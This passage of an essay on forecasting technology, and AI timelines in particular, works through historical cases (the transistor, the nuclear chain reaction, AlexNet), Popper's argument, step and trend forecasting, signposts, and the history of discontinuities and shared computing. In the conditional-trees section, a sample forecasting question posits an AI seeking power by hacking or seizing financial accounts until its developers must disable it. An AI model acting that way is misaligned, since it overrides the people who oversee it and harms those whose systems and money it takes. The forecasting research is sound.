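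For a history of technology, the change in relevance may matter more than the ten points. A historian who knows that the transistor succeeded will naturally pick out the experiments that led to it and leave out the other things that excited physicists in 1947. *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), a review of the original article and later studies, reports that warning people about the bias has no discernible effect, but that helping them reconstruct how things looked at the time might reduce it.

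### The transistor

By 1945 physicists knew that some semiconductors, such as germanium and silicon, could rectify a current, or let it through more easily in one direction than the other. Vacuum tubes could do this too, and adding a wire grid allowed them to amplify. Several scientists had therefore reasoned before the war that a semiconductor should be able to amplify too.

They also had most of the theory. In 1931 the British physicist Alan Wilson had published a quantum model in which both electrons and "holes" carry the current. Electrons are negative, while holes, the gaps left by missing electrons, behave like positive charges. In a treated crystal, one kind greatly outnumbers the other. Nelson found that researchers had focused almost exclusively on the more common kind and neglected the rarer kind, called minority carriers.

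Bell set up a new solid-state research group after the war, with about half a million dollars a year. William Shockley, one of its two leaders, strongly believed he could make an amplifier, though some of his colleagues were less optimistic. In its early reports, the group described its purpose as advancing knowledge of semiconductors, and better rectifiers seemed a likely result.

Shockley planned to use an electric field to change how many electrons were free to move inside the material. He calculated that this would amplify a current, but the effect was about a thousandth of what he expected and sometimes in the wrong direction. His colleague John Bardeen suggested that the field was acting on electrons trapped at the surface. In late 1947, during experiments that grew out of this idea, Bardeen and Walter Brattain placed two metal contacts close together on a germanium crystal. They were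 looking for something else, but found that connecting a battery to one contact increased the current through the other, so the device worked as an amplifier.

Everyone in the Bell Labs group understood how important the point-contact transistor was. Explaining how it worked drew their attention to minority carriers, and Shockley used these to design a better device, the junction transistor. He worked out its theory before anyone built one, and a reliable version followed in 1951.

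A well-informed forecaster in 1946 could have named the goal and probably the laboratory. But she would have expected Shockley's first design to work, and she would probably have left minority carriers off her list of missing steps, just as the physicists overlooked them. Nelson writes that the group never seems to have listed all the alternatives and picked the best, because it kept discovering new ones as it worked.

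Outsiders in 1948 also had little evidence that the transistor would become important. Bell's staff made each one by hand, and slamming a door could change how it performed. When Nelson's study appeared in 1962, vacuum tubes still brought in about twice as much money as transistors. The newspaper's modest report described the device fairly but gave readers little idea of what would follow.

### The nuclear chain reaction

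In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the time, told a meeting in Leicester that anyone who looked for a source of power in the transformation of atoms was talking moonshine. He was right about the reactions he knew. The year before, John Cockcroft and Ernest Walton had split lithium nuclei with protons in his laboratory. Each split released about 17 million electronvolts, over thirty times the energy of the proton that caused it. But at best about one proton in a hundred million split a nucleus, so the experimenters put in roughly three million times as much energy as they got out.

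Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist living in London, read about the speech in a newspaper and thought of a way around this. Nuclei repel protons but not neutrons, the uncharged particles that James Chadwick had discovered in 1932. If some element gave off two neutrons for each one it absorbed, the reaction could keep itself going. If each nucleus that splits causes *k* more to split, one split leads to *k*ⁿ splits in the *n*th round. This number shrinks towards zero if *k* is less than 1 and grows exponentially if *k* is more than 1. With *k* = 2, about 80 rounds would split every atom in a kilogram of uranium.

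Szilard knew what he needed but not which element would provide it. He patented the idea in 1934 and, after the War Office showed no interest, assigned the patent to the Admiralty to keep it secret. He considered beryllium and then indium, but neither worked. On 21 December 1938 he wrote to the Admiralty to suggest withdrawing the patent. That week in Berlin, the chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann were writing up a strange result. They had bombarded uranium with neutrons and found barium, an element little more than half as heavy.

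Physicists might have discovered nuclear fission in 1934, four years before they did. That year, Enrico Fermi's group in Rome bombarded uranium with neutrons and thought it had probably made new, heavier elements. Ida Noddack, a German chemist, objected that the nucleus might have broken into several large pieces. Physicists ignored her because they believed a neutron could only chip small fragments off a nucleus, and she did not do the experiment herself.

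When Hahn and Strassmann published, specialists recognised the importance of their result almost at once. Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch had already worked out that the uranium nucleus was splitting in two, which they called fission. American physicists heard the news in January 1939, and several laboratories confirmed it within days. By spring, groups in Paris and New York had shown that fission released extra neutrons, as Szilard had hoped. Physicists published about a hundred papers on fission that year. This is good evidence that the people best placed to judge a decisive step can recognise it at the time. It helped that Szilard had already asked the right question and that the test was quick, whereas a fair test of penicillin required a purified drug that took years to make.

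The physicists were far less certain about a bomb. Slow neutrons mainly split uranium-235, which makes up only one atom in 140 of natural uranium, and estimates of the natural uranium needed for a bomb were in the tons. Frisch judged a bomb practically impossible in a review article. Early in 1940, he and Rudolf Peierls calculated how much pure uranium-235 a bomb would need.

A lump of uranium produces neutrons throughout its volume, which grows with the cube of its radius. It loses them through its surface, which grows only with the square, so a large enough lump keeps enough neutrons to sustain a chain reaction. Frisch and Peierls estimated that about 600 grams of uranium-235 would be enough. The correct figure for a bare sphere is about 50 kilograms, but an aircraft could still carry that, and their memorandum persuaded the British government to take the bomb seriously. The calculation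 required no new experiment, so other physicists could have done it in 1939, but they had mostly been thinking about natural uranium.

After that, governments and scientists kept the important results secret. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that the leading American and British specialists had stopped publishing on fission. He took this as a sign that their research had become secret, and wrote to Stalin to urge work on a bomb.

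### Neural networks in 2012

A neural network is a program made of layers of simple linked units, and training adjusts the strengths of the links. In June 2012 the *New York Times* reported that Google had used 16,000 processor cores to train a network with about a billion links. The training lasted three days and used ten million still images from YouTube videos. Nobody had labelled the images, yet one of the network's units came to respond strongly to the faces of cats.

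That autumn, Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton at the University of Toronto won an image recognition contest with a network now known as AlexNet. They had trained it for five or six days on two graphics chips sold for video games. Programs could make five guesses for each photograph from a list of 1,000 categories. AlexNet missed the right answer 15.3 percent of the time, compared with 26.2 percent for the runner-up.

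Anyone following the news that summer would have had good reason to think Google's result was the more important one. It came from a rich company and a famous laboratory, and it beat the previous best score on a test with about 20,000 categories. The natural conclusion was that progress would depend on enormous clusters of ordinary processors. Within a year, however, a Stanford group that included one of the leaders of Google's project had trained a network of the same size on just three machines with graphics chips.

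AlexNet combined work from three largely separate fields. Its basic design, in which the same small pattern detector scans every part of an image, dated from the 1980s. Its chips came from the video game industry, and Nvidia had made them much easier to program for other purposes in 2007. Its 1.2 million labelled training photographs came from ImageNet, which computer vision researchers had released in 2009. Before then, someone judging the design by its results would have seen that it read handwritten digits well but did not clearly beat rival methods on ordinary photographs.

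Specialists soon recognised what AlexNet had done. Some vision researchers doubted at first that the method would work as well on other tasks. But by December 2012 several large companies were bidding for the tiny firm the three researchers had set up, and Google bought it for a reported 44 million dollars. Most of the leading entries in the next year's contest used similar networks. The contest had made AlexNet's advance much easier to recognise by giving everyone the same photographs and scoring rule.

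AlexNet may not have been decisive in the sense of preventing a long delay. A Swiss group had already trained similar networks on graphics chips and won smaller contests in 2011, so someone else would probably have taken the same step within a year or two. Google's network may also have been at least as important as AlexNet in the long run. It learned from unlabelled data, as later language models mostly did, although by a different method. In 2013 an expert could be confident that AlexNet mattered for recognising images, but would have found it much harder to say what it meant for generating text.

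### Popper's argument

The philosopher Karl Popper thought that some of this difficulty was a matter of logic. In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), he attacked theories, such as Karl Marx's, that claim to predict the future from laws of history. McDonough (2021), in *Popper’s Argument against Spengler’s “Historicism”*, sets out his argument in five steps:

1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
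2. We cannot predict, by rational or scientific methods, how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. We therefore cannot predict the future course of history.
4. There can therefore be no theory of history comparable to theoretical physics.
5. The basic aim of these theories of history is therefore mistaken.

Hardly anyone disputes the first step. McDonough's example is Thomas Malthus, who predicted that population growth would lead to mass starvation but could not know how much farming would improve. The argument depends mostly on the second step. Popper reasoned that if we already knew today what we will discover tomorrow, it would not be a discovery. He accepted that this was not a proof, but he also claimed to have a formal one. *Can we predict the future course of history?* describes it as showing that no scientific predictor, human or machine, can predict its own future results by scientific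 methods.

The third step is weaker than it sounds, because Popper ruled out historical predictions only to the extent that new knowledge could affect them. He allowed predictions that certain developments will follow under certain conditions. This exception does little to help anyone forecasting a technology, since new knowledge nearly always affects how the technology develops.

Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* objects that the second step is true only by definition. If "future knowledge" means what people will know later and do not know now, then nobody has it now, but this does not show how much of it there will be or how important it will be. The objection seems right. The claim that discoveries will keep surprising us rests on the long record of past surprises, which is strong evidence but does not make the claim logically necessary.

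The more useful reply for forecasters is that people can predict that a problem will be solved without knowing the solution. Mises Wire mentions people in the early twentieth century who predicted television but could not have built a set. Shockley similarly predicted a solid-state amplifier, and he was right even though his first design failed.

Such predictions often get the date wrong. In 1955 the Indian physicist Homi Bhabha predicted that within twenty years someone would find a way to control the release of fusion energy. He described the goal clearly and had sound physical reasons for thinking it possible, but nobody had done it by 1975. Szilard had even better reasons for expecting a chain reaction, but he gave up on it in the same week as the discovery that made it possible.

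The reply also works only for problems that someone has already stated. Bell's 1958 application for a laser patent mentioned communications, but it would have been very hard at the time to predict when lasers would transform the telephone network, because Kao and Hockham did not set out the problem of making a clear enough fibre until 1966. The reply does not help anyone recognise the solution when it appears, either. To know in 1934 that uranium was the element Szilard needed, a forecaster would have had to know about fission, which is the kind of knowledge that Popper thought nobody could have in advance.

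A timeline forecast for AI usually specifies a capability and leaves the method open, so Popper's argument does not rule it out. The argument applies much more strongly to a forecast based on a complete list of the missing steps. Korzekwa thinks AI is unlikely to follow the usual pattern of past technologies. If it does, he writes, researchers will probably still be arguing about which methods can produce the most important capabilities, and whether any can, right up until someone demonstrates those capabilities.

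## Forecasting from steps and forecasting from trends

A forecaster who doubts that her list of missing steps is complete can still use it, or she can forecast from a trend instead. In a step-based forecast, she lists the steps she knows are missing, estimates how long each will take, and combines the estimates into a date. In a trend-based forecast, she picks a measure of performance, such as the rating of the best chess program, and extends its past growth to estimate when it will reach a given level. She doesn't need to know what will cause the growth. Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe trend extrapolation as probably the most widely used statistical method of forecasting.

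Forecasting from steps suits a technology that, like the atomic bomb in 1940, needs only a few more things, each of which someone can describe. Forecasting from trends works better when many people are improving a technology a little at a time and its progress is easy to measure.

### Combining estimates for several steps

Suppose a technology needs three more steps, each of which takes five years on average. If each step has a constant chance of success per year once work on it begins, its median time is about three and a half years. The forecast then depends on how the steps depend on one another.

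If each step can start only when the previous one is finished, the total time is *T* = *t*₁ + *t*₂ + *t*₃. If teams can work on all three steps at once, the earlier model of routes applies, and *T* is the longest of the three times when every step is needed and the shortest when any one is enough.

| How the steps fit together | Median time | Chance of finishing within 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| One after another | 13.4 years | 32% |
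| At the same time, all needed | 7.9 years | 65% |
| At the same time, any one enough | 1.2 years | over 99% |

A forecaster can add the average times of steps in sequence, but not their medians. If three steps each have a median of about three and a half years, the medians add up to a little over ten years, but the chance of finishing all three steps by then is only about 35 percent. A step can overrun by far more than it can finish early, so the delay from one slow step is often longer than the time saved on two quick ones.

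The most common mistake is probably leaving out steps. If the sequence has five steps and the forecaster has thought of only three, the chance of finishing within ten years is 5 percent, not 32 percent. Even experts who have a working predecessor to study make this mistake, as the Defense Department's engineers did with the Lance missile. One remedy is to check how complete similar lists turned out to be. If they usually contained about 60 percent of the steps, a list of three means there are probably about five steps.

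Another mistake is to treat the steps as independent when they aren't, which can make success look too unlikely. Suppose a technology needs ten steps by 2040 and each has an 80 percent chance. If the steps are independent, the chance of all ten is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 percent. In practice, steps often succeed or fail together because they depend on the same funding, tools or basic idea. Suppose conditions are equally likely to be good, giving each step a 99 percent chance, or bad, giving each a 61 percent chance. Each step still has an 80 percent chance overall, but the chance of all ten is now about 46 percent.

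The multiplication also assumes that a failed step has no substitute. If every step has a backup that works half the time when the first method fails, each step's chance rises to 90 percent. The chance that all ten succeed is then 35 percent, even if they are independent.

The correct rule for two steps is P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A), so the forecaster should estimate each step's probability assuming the earlier steps have succeeded. A field that has just solved nine hard problems is probably well funded and using the right approach, so it is more likely to solve the tenth than it seemed at the start.

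### Signposts

A signpost is an observable event, named in advance, whose occurrence or absence should change a forecast. Suppose a forecaster gives a technology a 30 percent chance of arriving by 2040 and names a milestone to look for by 2030. She thinks the milestone is 80 percent likely if the technology is on course for 2040 and 30 percent likely if it isn't. If she sees the milestone, her forecast becomes

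(0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.3) = 0.24 / 0.45 ≈ 53 percent

If 2030 passes without it, her forecast becomes

(0.3 × 0.2) / (0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.7) = 0.06 / 0.55 ≈ 11 percent

She has a 45 percent chance of seeing the milestone, and the average of the two new forecasts, weighted by their chances, is the 30 percent she started with. Anyone who would raise a forecast on seeing a milestone must therefore be willing to lower it if the milestone doesn't come. Writing the numbers down beforehand makes it harder to avoid lowering the forecast and protects against hindsight bias.

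A milestone that is equally likely either way should not change the forecast, however impressive it looks. Several milestones together can change it a great deal. A second milestone with the same probabilities would raise the forecast from 53 to 75 percent, but only if it is independent evidence. Two records broken by the same program in the same month overlap as evidence, so they should count as closer to one milestone than two.

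Sarma and colleagues advise governments to decide in advance which events would make them reassess their plans for AI. They suggest two such events: AI systems becoming able to complete software projects lasting several weeks on their own, and AI substantially automating more than half of AI research. Either would call for revising the assumptions behind longer timelines. The first is easier to check, since outsiders can give a system a project and see whether the result works. The share of research automated depends on how one divides research into tasks, and the companies with the best data may be reluctant to share it.

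### Canaries

A forecaster still has to find good signposts. *Artificial Canaries* (Cremer and Whittlestone, 2024) proposes a method for finding them, first published in 2021. The paper calls these signposts canaries, after the birds that miners took underground to warn them of bad air.

The method begins with experts listing milestones on the way to some important event. Cremer and Whittlestone advise asking machine learning researchers what the methods they use every day cannot do, then turning each limitation into a milestone. They advise against asking what human-level AI requires, because the researchers are not experts in that. The experts then draw a causal map, in which an arrow from A to B means that progress on A allows progress on B. A canary is a milestone with many arrows leading out of it, or a bottleneck that must be passed to reach other important milestones.

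To illustrate the method, they used earlier interviews in which Cremer had asked 25 experts, from fields including computer science and neuroscience, what was preventing machine learning from reaching roughly the level of an average adult at economically useful tasks. They drew the map themselves and found three candidate canaries:

- representations that separate the elements of a situation, so that a program can recombine them, as a speaker does with words;
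- flexible memory, which would let a program store knowledge, reuse it and keep learning;
- the ability to reason about things that are not visible in a scene, such as another person's intentions.

The map is a demonstration, and Cremer and Whittlestone call it far from definitive. It has the weaknesses of any list of steps. A milestone may be necessary on one route but not on another, like the very light engine that Edison thought an aeroplane needed. The number of arrows leaving a milestone also depends on how finely the experts divide the milestones it leads to. Flexible memory can't serve as a signpost until someone specifies a test for it, because people could otherwise argue for years about whether a program has it.

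Their other example, using AI to manipulate voters, is narrower and easier to check. They suggest asking people who run online campaigns what limits them. If the campaigners said that voters stop replying once they notice they are talking to a program, researchers could map the advances in language processing that would make such programs more convincing.

Cremer and Whittlestone would set a low threshold for calling something a canary, because they think it better to waste some effort on false alarms than to miss an important change. That is reasonable when watching a milestone takes little effort, though a long list of canaries would divide people's attention. They also warn that a good map might help researchers reach the milestones sooner, and that the later steps could follow a canary too quickly for anyone to prepare.

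### Conditional trees

The Forecasting Research Institute went further and measured how useful each signpost would be. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) tried this on the question of whether AI will cause the human population to fall below 5,000 before 2100. That question is about risk, but the method would work just as well for forecasting when advanced AI will arrive.

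They interviewed 21 experts, mostly specialists in AI risk, and three "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting shorter-term events. Each interview lasted about an hour. The interviewee gave a probability for the final outcome, then named events that had at least a 10 percent chance of happening and would change that probability substantially. These events usually formed a path through three dates, such as 2030, 2050 and 2070. Anyone whose idea became one of the most valuable questions would receive $1,000.

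The researchers turned the answers into 75 questions with precise criteria. One is whether an AI that cost more than five million dollars will show power-seeking behaviour, such as hacking or taking control of financial accounts, that forces developers to disable or destroy it.

They scored each question by its value of information, which is how much the answer would change a person's forecast on average. A simple version is the average size of the change. In the signpost example above, the forecast has a 45 percent chance of rising by 23 points and a 55 percent chance of falling by 19 points, so the average change is 21 points. An event that would raise the same forecast from 30 to 90 percent, but has only a 1 percent chance of happening, gives an average change of just over one point. It is therefore a poor thing to watch for, despite its importance.

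Eight superforecasters spent about a minute scoring each of the 75 questions. The researchers used these scores, along with rankings by colleagues who knew the experts' views, to choose a shorter list. They included two questions from the lower half of the rankings as a check. The superforecasters then spent about 20 minutes on each question on the shorter list.

They compared 13 of their questions with ten popular ones from public forecasting websites, and nine of the 13 scored higher than all ten. Among questions that will have an answer by 2030, theirs were nine times as informative on average. The best question, about AI causing large numbers of deaths and governments responding ineffectively, would remove about 6 percent of the superforecasters' uncertainty, compared with about 0.3 percent for the best popular question.

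The ninefold difference probably overstates the advantage of the interviews. The same eight people helped choose the questions and then scored them, and the popular questions had attracted forecasters for reasons other than their value as signposts. Opinions also varied widely. One strongly positive answer raised the score of a leading question, and for every question at least one respondent expected to learn almost nothing from the answer. The scores also record how much people expect to change their minds, which may differ from how much they actually will. The first real check will come when the 2030 questions are resolved.

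Even the best question would leave most of the uncertainty unresolved, so a forecaster will probably need to follow several events. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) invites the public to forecast four of the most informative signposts and say how each would change their view of the final outcome.

### Why trends can continue when nobody can see how

A trend-based forecast has a great advantage over a list of steps because the trend already includes the effects of steps nobody foresaw. If unforeseen steps have contributed to a measure at a fairly steady rate for 50 years, extending the trend assumes that they will continue to do so.

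Forecasting from trends works best when progress comes from many small steps, because those that are larger than average and those that are smaller tend to offset each other. Suppose *n* independent steps contribute to a decade's progress, with an average size *m* and a standard deviation *s*. Their total has an average of *nm* and a standard deviation of *s*√*n*, so its relative spread is *s*/(*m*√*n*). If *s* equals *m*, the relative spread is 50 percent for four steps and 10 percent for 100.

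Computer chips are the standard example. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) recalls that in the mid-1970s, as the smallest details on a chip approached three micrometres, experienced engineers wrote articles warning that chips could not shrink much further. These details were barely larger than the wavelength of the light that printed them. Components contained so few impurity atoms that chance variation would soon spoil most of them. Chips were also about to become too hot, and stray radiation was making small memory cells lose their contents.

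Manufacturers overcame all of these problems, and progress sped up. They used shorter-wavelength light, placed the impurities more precisely, lowered the voltage and changed the packaging. Moravec writes that many of the solutions had existed in research laboratories for years. Engineers had hardly noticed them because they were busy perfecting the existing process. Once the need became urgent, companies spent enormous sums turning laboratory methods into production methods.

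This suggests another reason trends can be smooth. The steps were not independent, because trouble with one part of the process drew money and people to it, as happens with Hughes's reverse salients. An engineer who listed the unsolved problems in 1975 could have been right about every one of them and still made a much worse forecast than someone who extrapolated the trend.

Moravec's own forecast also shows that a forecaster can be right about the trend without being right about the steps. By 1996 the details had shrunk to 0.1 micrometres and the warnings had returned. He expected miniaturisation to continue, and it did. But he thought devices based on quantum interference might take over, whereas manufacturers kept the conventional transistor and changed its insulating materials and shape.

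However, heat stopped processors' clock speeds from rising much after about 2005, although the number of transistors on a chip kept increasing. Moravec thought the solutions came because there was enough money in finding them, which is not true of every technology. Speed records for jet aircraft rose rapidly in the 1950s and 1960s, but the record set in 1976 still stood 50 years later because few customers would pay for anything faster.

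### How often trends jump

A discontinuity is a jump in a measure of performance worth many years of progress at the earlier rate. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), last updated substantially in 2020, is the largest attempt to find out how common such jumps are. The researchers calculated the size of each one as

(new value − last value) / (yearly progress before) − years since the last value

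If a measure had been growing by two units a year and then rose from 600 to 800 in five years, it made 100 years of progress at its earlier rate in five years, a jump of 95 years. The study counted jumps of at least ten years, called those of at least 100 years large, and called a jump robust if it clearly departed from a well-established trend.

They examined 38 trends in about 21 areas, including ship size, explosives and chess programs.

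| | All jumps of 10 years or more | Large jumps | Large and robust jumps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number found | 88 | 39 | 14 |
| Trends with at least one | 20 | 15 | 12 |

Ten events produced the 14 large and robust jumps: an Egyptian pyramid, the steamship *Great Eastern*, the first two working transatlantic telegraph cables, the first non-stop transatlantic flight, the George Washington Bridge, a German gun that shelled Paris in the First World War, nuclear weapons, the intercontinental missile and a ceramic superconductor.

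The researchers looked for trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so their figures are a loose upper bound for similar technologies. Even so, several famous advances caused no jump of ten years or more in the measures the researchers checked. Penicillin caused none in deaths from syphilis, and AlexNet caused none in image recognition, although the AlexNet trend was only two years long.

The size of a jump in years can also mislead. The list rightly includes the telegraph, but it also includes a jump of 1,465 years for Columbus's second voyage, which crossed the Atlantic at 5.8 knots. A jump is large in years when earlier progress was very slow. Its size also depends on the curve used to represent the earlier trend. The *Great Eastern*, which weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, was about 400 years ahead of a steady exponential trend. But the size of British warships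 had been growing faster and faster, and on a curve that allows for this the ship was only 11 to 13 years early. The same curve predicted ships of unlimited size within about a decade, whereas *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports that it apparently took about 40 years to build a larger ship.

Jumps were much more common in measures of a product's features, such as a ship's size, which had 4.6 jumps per trend on average, than in all other measures, which had 0.7. A builder can often improve one feature sharply by giving up others. The Paris gun fired shells about 25 miles high, compared with one mile for the previous record, but it was too inaccurate to hit anything smaller than a city. Nuclear weapons released thousands of times more energy per kilogram than earlier explosives, but it is not clear that they were any cheaper for the same effect. A forecaster should therefore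 expect fewer jumps in overall usefulness or cost than in a single feature.

In the study, a trend had about 0.001 large, robust jumps a year on average, which implies a chance of roughly 2 percent in any 20-year period. The rate for a modern technology is probably higher, because the average covers some very long histories and most of the jumps came after 1800. But large, robust jumps also accounted for about 14 percent of a trend's total progress on average, and this is the relevant figure for forecasting whether a given level of performance will arrive in a jump. Since the researchers chose trends that seemed likely to jump, a reasonable estimate might be somewhat below 14 percent.

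### When the rate of progress changes

A technology's rate of progress can change without a sudden jump. Korzekwa multiplied the amount of information a communication system carries by the distance it carries it, and found that this measure doubled every six years before optical fibre and every two years afterwards. AI Impacts found no jump equal to even ten years of progress in the same measure. But over 12 years, a measure that doubles every six years grows fourfold, while one that doubles every two years grows 64-fold. A forecast that extended the old trend would therefore have been nearly right at first but about 16 times too low after 12 years.

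The laser made a bigger difference. The intensity of the brightest artificial light doubled about every ten years from 1800 to 1945. After 1960 it doubled about every six months for more than 15 years, which is 30 doublings, or a billionfold increase. At the earlier rate it would not have tripled in that time. Grace also finds a huge acceleration. She gives a much slower rate for the earlier period, about half a percent a year, probably because she counts from an earlier date.

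Grace noticed that jumps in a trend tend to coincide with sharp changes in its rate of progress. Fifteen of the 38 trends had such a change, and in 14 of those at least one change coincided with a jump. She describes this as a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds, a forecaster who sees a jump should consider that growth may be faster afterward, rather than just adding the jump to the old trend.

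Korzekwa attributes this pattern to new methods starting out crude, which leaves many easy improvements to make. He considers it less reliable than the tendency of first versions to perform poorly. Computer hardware is an obvious exception, since it improved smoothly through major changes in the underlying technology. He also points out that a single accelerating curve can fit the whole history of telecommunications, so fibre may have continued an acceleration already under way.

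### Hanson and the lumpiness of innovation

The economist Robin Hanson has argued for years that innovation is rarely lumpy, meaning that most of its value comes from many small advances rather than a few big ones. He applies this to AI in his 2023 essay *What are reasonable AI fears?* If he is right, AI should improve fairly steadily and many organisations should share in the progress. A single large discovery, by contrast, could put one team far ahead.

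Hanson argues in part that textbooks make progress look simpler than it is. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he says that people often reduce an academic field to a few elegant ideas, whereas living things and industries advance through lots of little things. He expects intelligence to be more like an industry, with most of the value in specialised tools. He has also pointed out that citations are spread among papers in much the same way in most disciplines, and he sees no reason to think AI research is an exception. This is weaker evidence, because citations measure attention, and in every discipline a few papers receive a large share of them.

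The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky disagreed and cited AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 program that taught itself the board game Go and soon surpassed programs that had learned from human games. Hanson replied that one big advance is weak evidence of how common big advances are, just as one large earthquake is weak evidence of how often earthquakes happen. This is a good reply to a single example, but it doesn't establish how many examples would be enough to show that big advances are common.

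A commenter on *Conversation on technology forecasting and gradualism*, a published debate about AI, used a sample of 50 technologies to estimate how often technologies develop discontinuously. He judged that 12 of them, or 24 percent, had a big discontinuity at some point. He made these judgements quickly from general histories, and others disputed several. For example, he counted the type of transistor that made modern chips possible, but another commenter cited data showing that the cost of computation fell at practically the same rate before and after its invention.

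Other readers accepted the 24 percent figure but not its use for AI. They pointed out that it is the chance of a jump at some point in a technology's whole history, whereas the debate was about a jump at the moment AI reaches general intelligence. The chance of a jump at that moment should be much lower, unless something makes a jump more likely then.

A reader of Hanson's essay objected that an AI able to improve itself would be both broadly useful and very fast to advance, so these two rare properties could easily occur together. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* describes the argument that each improvement would make the next one easier, so progress could become very rapid. It adds that this would not strictly be a discontinuity. The result would look more like the accelerating curve for ships. A forecaster might partly predict such a curve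 from the earlier points but could not safely extend it very far.

More recent evidence from AI is mixed. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) measures how much several changes in method each improved language model training. In small training runs, a handful of changes accounted for most of the gains and many contributed little, which is lumpier than Hanson's view suggests. But if a big idea's advantage grows with the size of the training run, its benefit arrives gradually as developers acquire more computing power.

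Hanson is probably right about what usually happens. AI Impacts' results broadly support him, since most progress came outside large, robust jumps even in trends chosen because they were likely to have them. His argument is a good reason to start from the trend but a poor reason to rule out a jump, particularly for someone who would be badly hurt by one.

### Trends that reach a threshold

A forecaster can predict some jumps by combining a trend with a list of requirements. Grace gives the example of flight across the Atlantic. The Wrights' first aeroplane flew at about 30 miles per hour, roughly the average speed of the fastest ocean liner in 1909. If it could have crossed the ocean in 1903, it would have been only about six years ahead of the ships. But aeroplanes did not have the range until 1919, and by then they were about four times as fast as a liner, so sixteen years of fairly steady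 improvement appeared in the record for crossing speed all at once.

The intercontinental missile was even more predictable. It coasts for most of its flight, so it can cross the Atlantic only at about 7,000 knots or more, while the fastest aeroplane to cross by 1945 averaged 288 knots. Someone who knew the required speed and was following the progress of rockets could have seen that the next record might be more than 20 times the last. From the crossing records alone, they would have expected another small improvement in the 1950s.

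Steady progress in AI could produce a jump in the same way. Suppose a project has 100 stages and a program must get every one right on the first try. At 98 percent reliability per stage, it completes 13 percent of such projects, and at 99.8 percent it completes 82 percent. A forecaster who counted only finished projects might be surprised, but one who tracked the error rate would have seen it falling from 2 percent to 0.2 percent.

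## Shared computing and the power available to one AI program

Computing trends usually measure how much capacity exists, or how much a dollar buys. An AI program can use only the share its developers give it, and that share can provide the same amount of computing power for decades while computers improve greatly. A forecaster who extends a computing trend therefore also has to predict how people will share the machines.

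### Time-sharing, cloud computing and clusters

In shared computing, many users or tasks use the same machines, or many machines work on one task. Time-sharing, which universities developed in the early 1960s, lets many people use one computer at once. The processor works on each person's job for a fraction of a second before moving to the next. This works well for people who spend most of their time typing and thinking, but poorly for AI research, because AI programs can keep a processor busy for hours.

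In *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, Moravec (1978) estimated that time-sharing left each user with about a tenth of the power of a typical AI laboratory's computer. Writing a program in a convenient language could slow it by another factor of 10 to 100. His own program used a television camera to steer a vehicle and took several minutes to process each picture. He often needed tens of pictures to tell whether a change had helped, so one test took hours. He could not reasonably try some promising ideas because they would have slowed the program by another factor of 10 or 100.

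In cloud computing, customers rent machines from a large pool that another company owns. Amazon began renting out computers by the hour in 2006. If a chip costs $2 an hour, a customer can rent a thousand chips for an hour for $2,000, the same price as renting one chip for six weeks. A small organisation can therefore briefly give one program far more computing power than it could afford to own, if the pool has a thousand chips free and the program can use them all at once.

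Many machines can also work on a single task, whether they are clustered in one building, spread across distant data centres, or in volunteers' homes. SETI@home, which began in 1999, used volunteers' computers to search radio telescope data for signals from other civilisations. Each computer could analyse its own piece of data without the others' results, so a slow connection was good enough, but few AI programs can be divided so easily.

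### Moravec's thirty-year freeze

In his 1998 article on computer hardware and the brain, Moravec argued that AI had "marked time" for thirty of its first fifty years. By his account, computer capacity doubled every two years until about 1980 and every 18 months during the 1980s. At those rates, capacity grew about 100,000-fold (2^10 × 2^6.7) from 1960 to 1990. But over the same period, the computing power available to a typical AI program stayed at about 1 MIPS (a million instructions per second).

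In the 1950s a handful of AI centres had the largest computers of the day. Funding then became scarcer and the number of research groups grew, so the groups bought cheaper machines. The table combines prices and speeds from Moravec's two articles.

| Period | Typical machine | Price | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960s | PDP-6 | a few million dollars | a good fraction of 1 MIPS |
| 1970s | PDP-10 | about $500,000 when new | just under 1 MIPS |
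| Early 1980s | Vax | $100,000 | 1 MIPS |
| Mid-1980s | Sun-3 workstation | $10,000 | about 1 MIPS |
| 1990 | Cheap personal computer | $1,000 | 1 MIPS |

In *The big freeze*, a chart from his book *Robot*, Moravec (1998) describes this as dilution, because a growing number of machines absorbed the gains in efficiency. By 1990 the machines were so cheap that nobody had a reason to buy anything cheaper, and further gains went into speed. The power available to one program then doubled roughly every year, reaching 500 MIPS by 1998 and, according to a later slide, *AI's Sudden Boil*, 1,000 MIPS by 2000.

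The computing power available to one AI program probably grew more than the table suggests. The table gives speeds for whole machines, but Moravec estimated in 1978 that a PDP-10 user got only about a tenth of the machine's power. Researchers who moved to their own workstations in the 1980s therefore got perhaps ten times as much power as before, even though the new machines were no faster. That gain is still a tiny part of the general improvement in computers.

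Several long-standing projects succeeded once the freeze ended. In 1996 a program called EQP proved an algebra conjecture that mathematicians had failed to prove for sixty years. It ran for five weeks on a 50-MIPS computer, so the same run would have taken almost five years at 1 MIPS. Programs that recognised printed letters relied on rules written by people at 10 MIPS, but above 100 MIPS they could learn unusual typefaces from examples.

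Chess was the most visible exception to the freeze in computing power available to AI programs. It was so prestigious that IBM, Control Data, Cray and other companies lent their best machines. In March 1977 a program running on a computer about 20 times as fast as earlier chess machines won the Minnesota Open against strong human players. By 1997 Deep Blue was examining 200 million positions a second. An ordinary computer needed about 16,000 instructions per position, so Deep Blue was equivalent to an ordinary computer running at about 3 million MIPS, though only for chess. Moravec also named oil exploration and intelligence gathering as exceptions, which paid well enough to justify the largest computers.

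### Human-level hardware for $1,000

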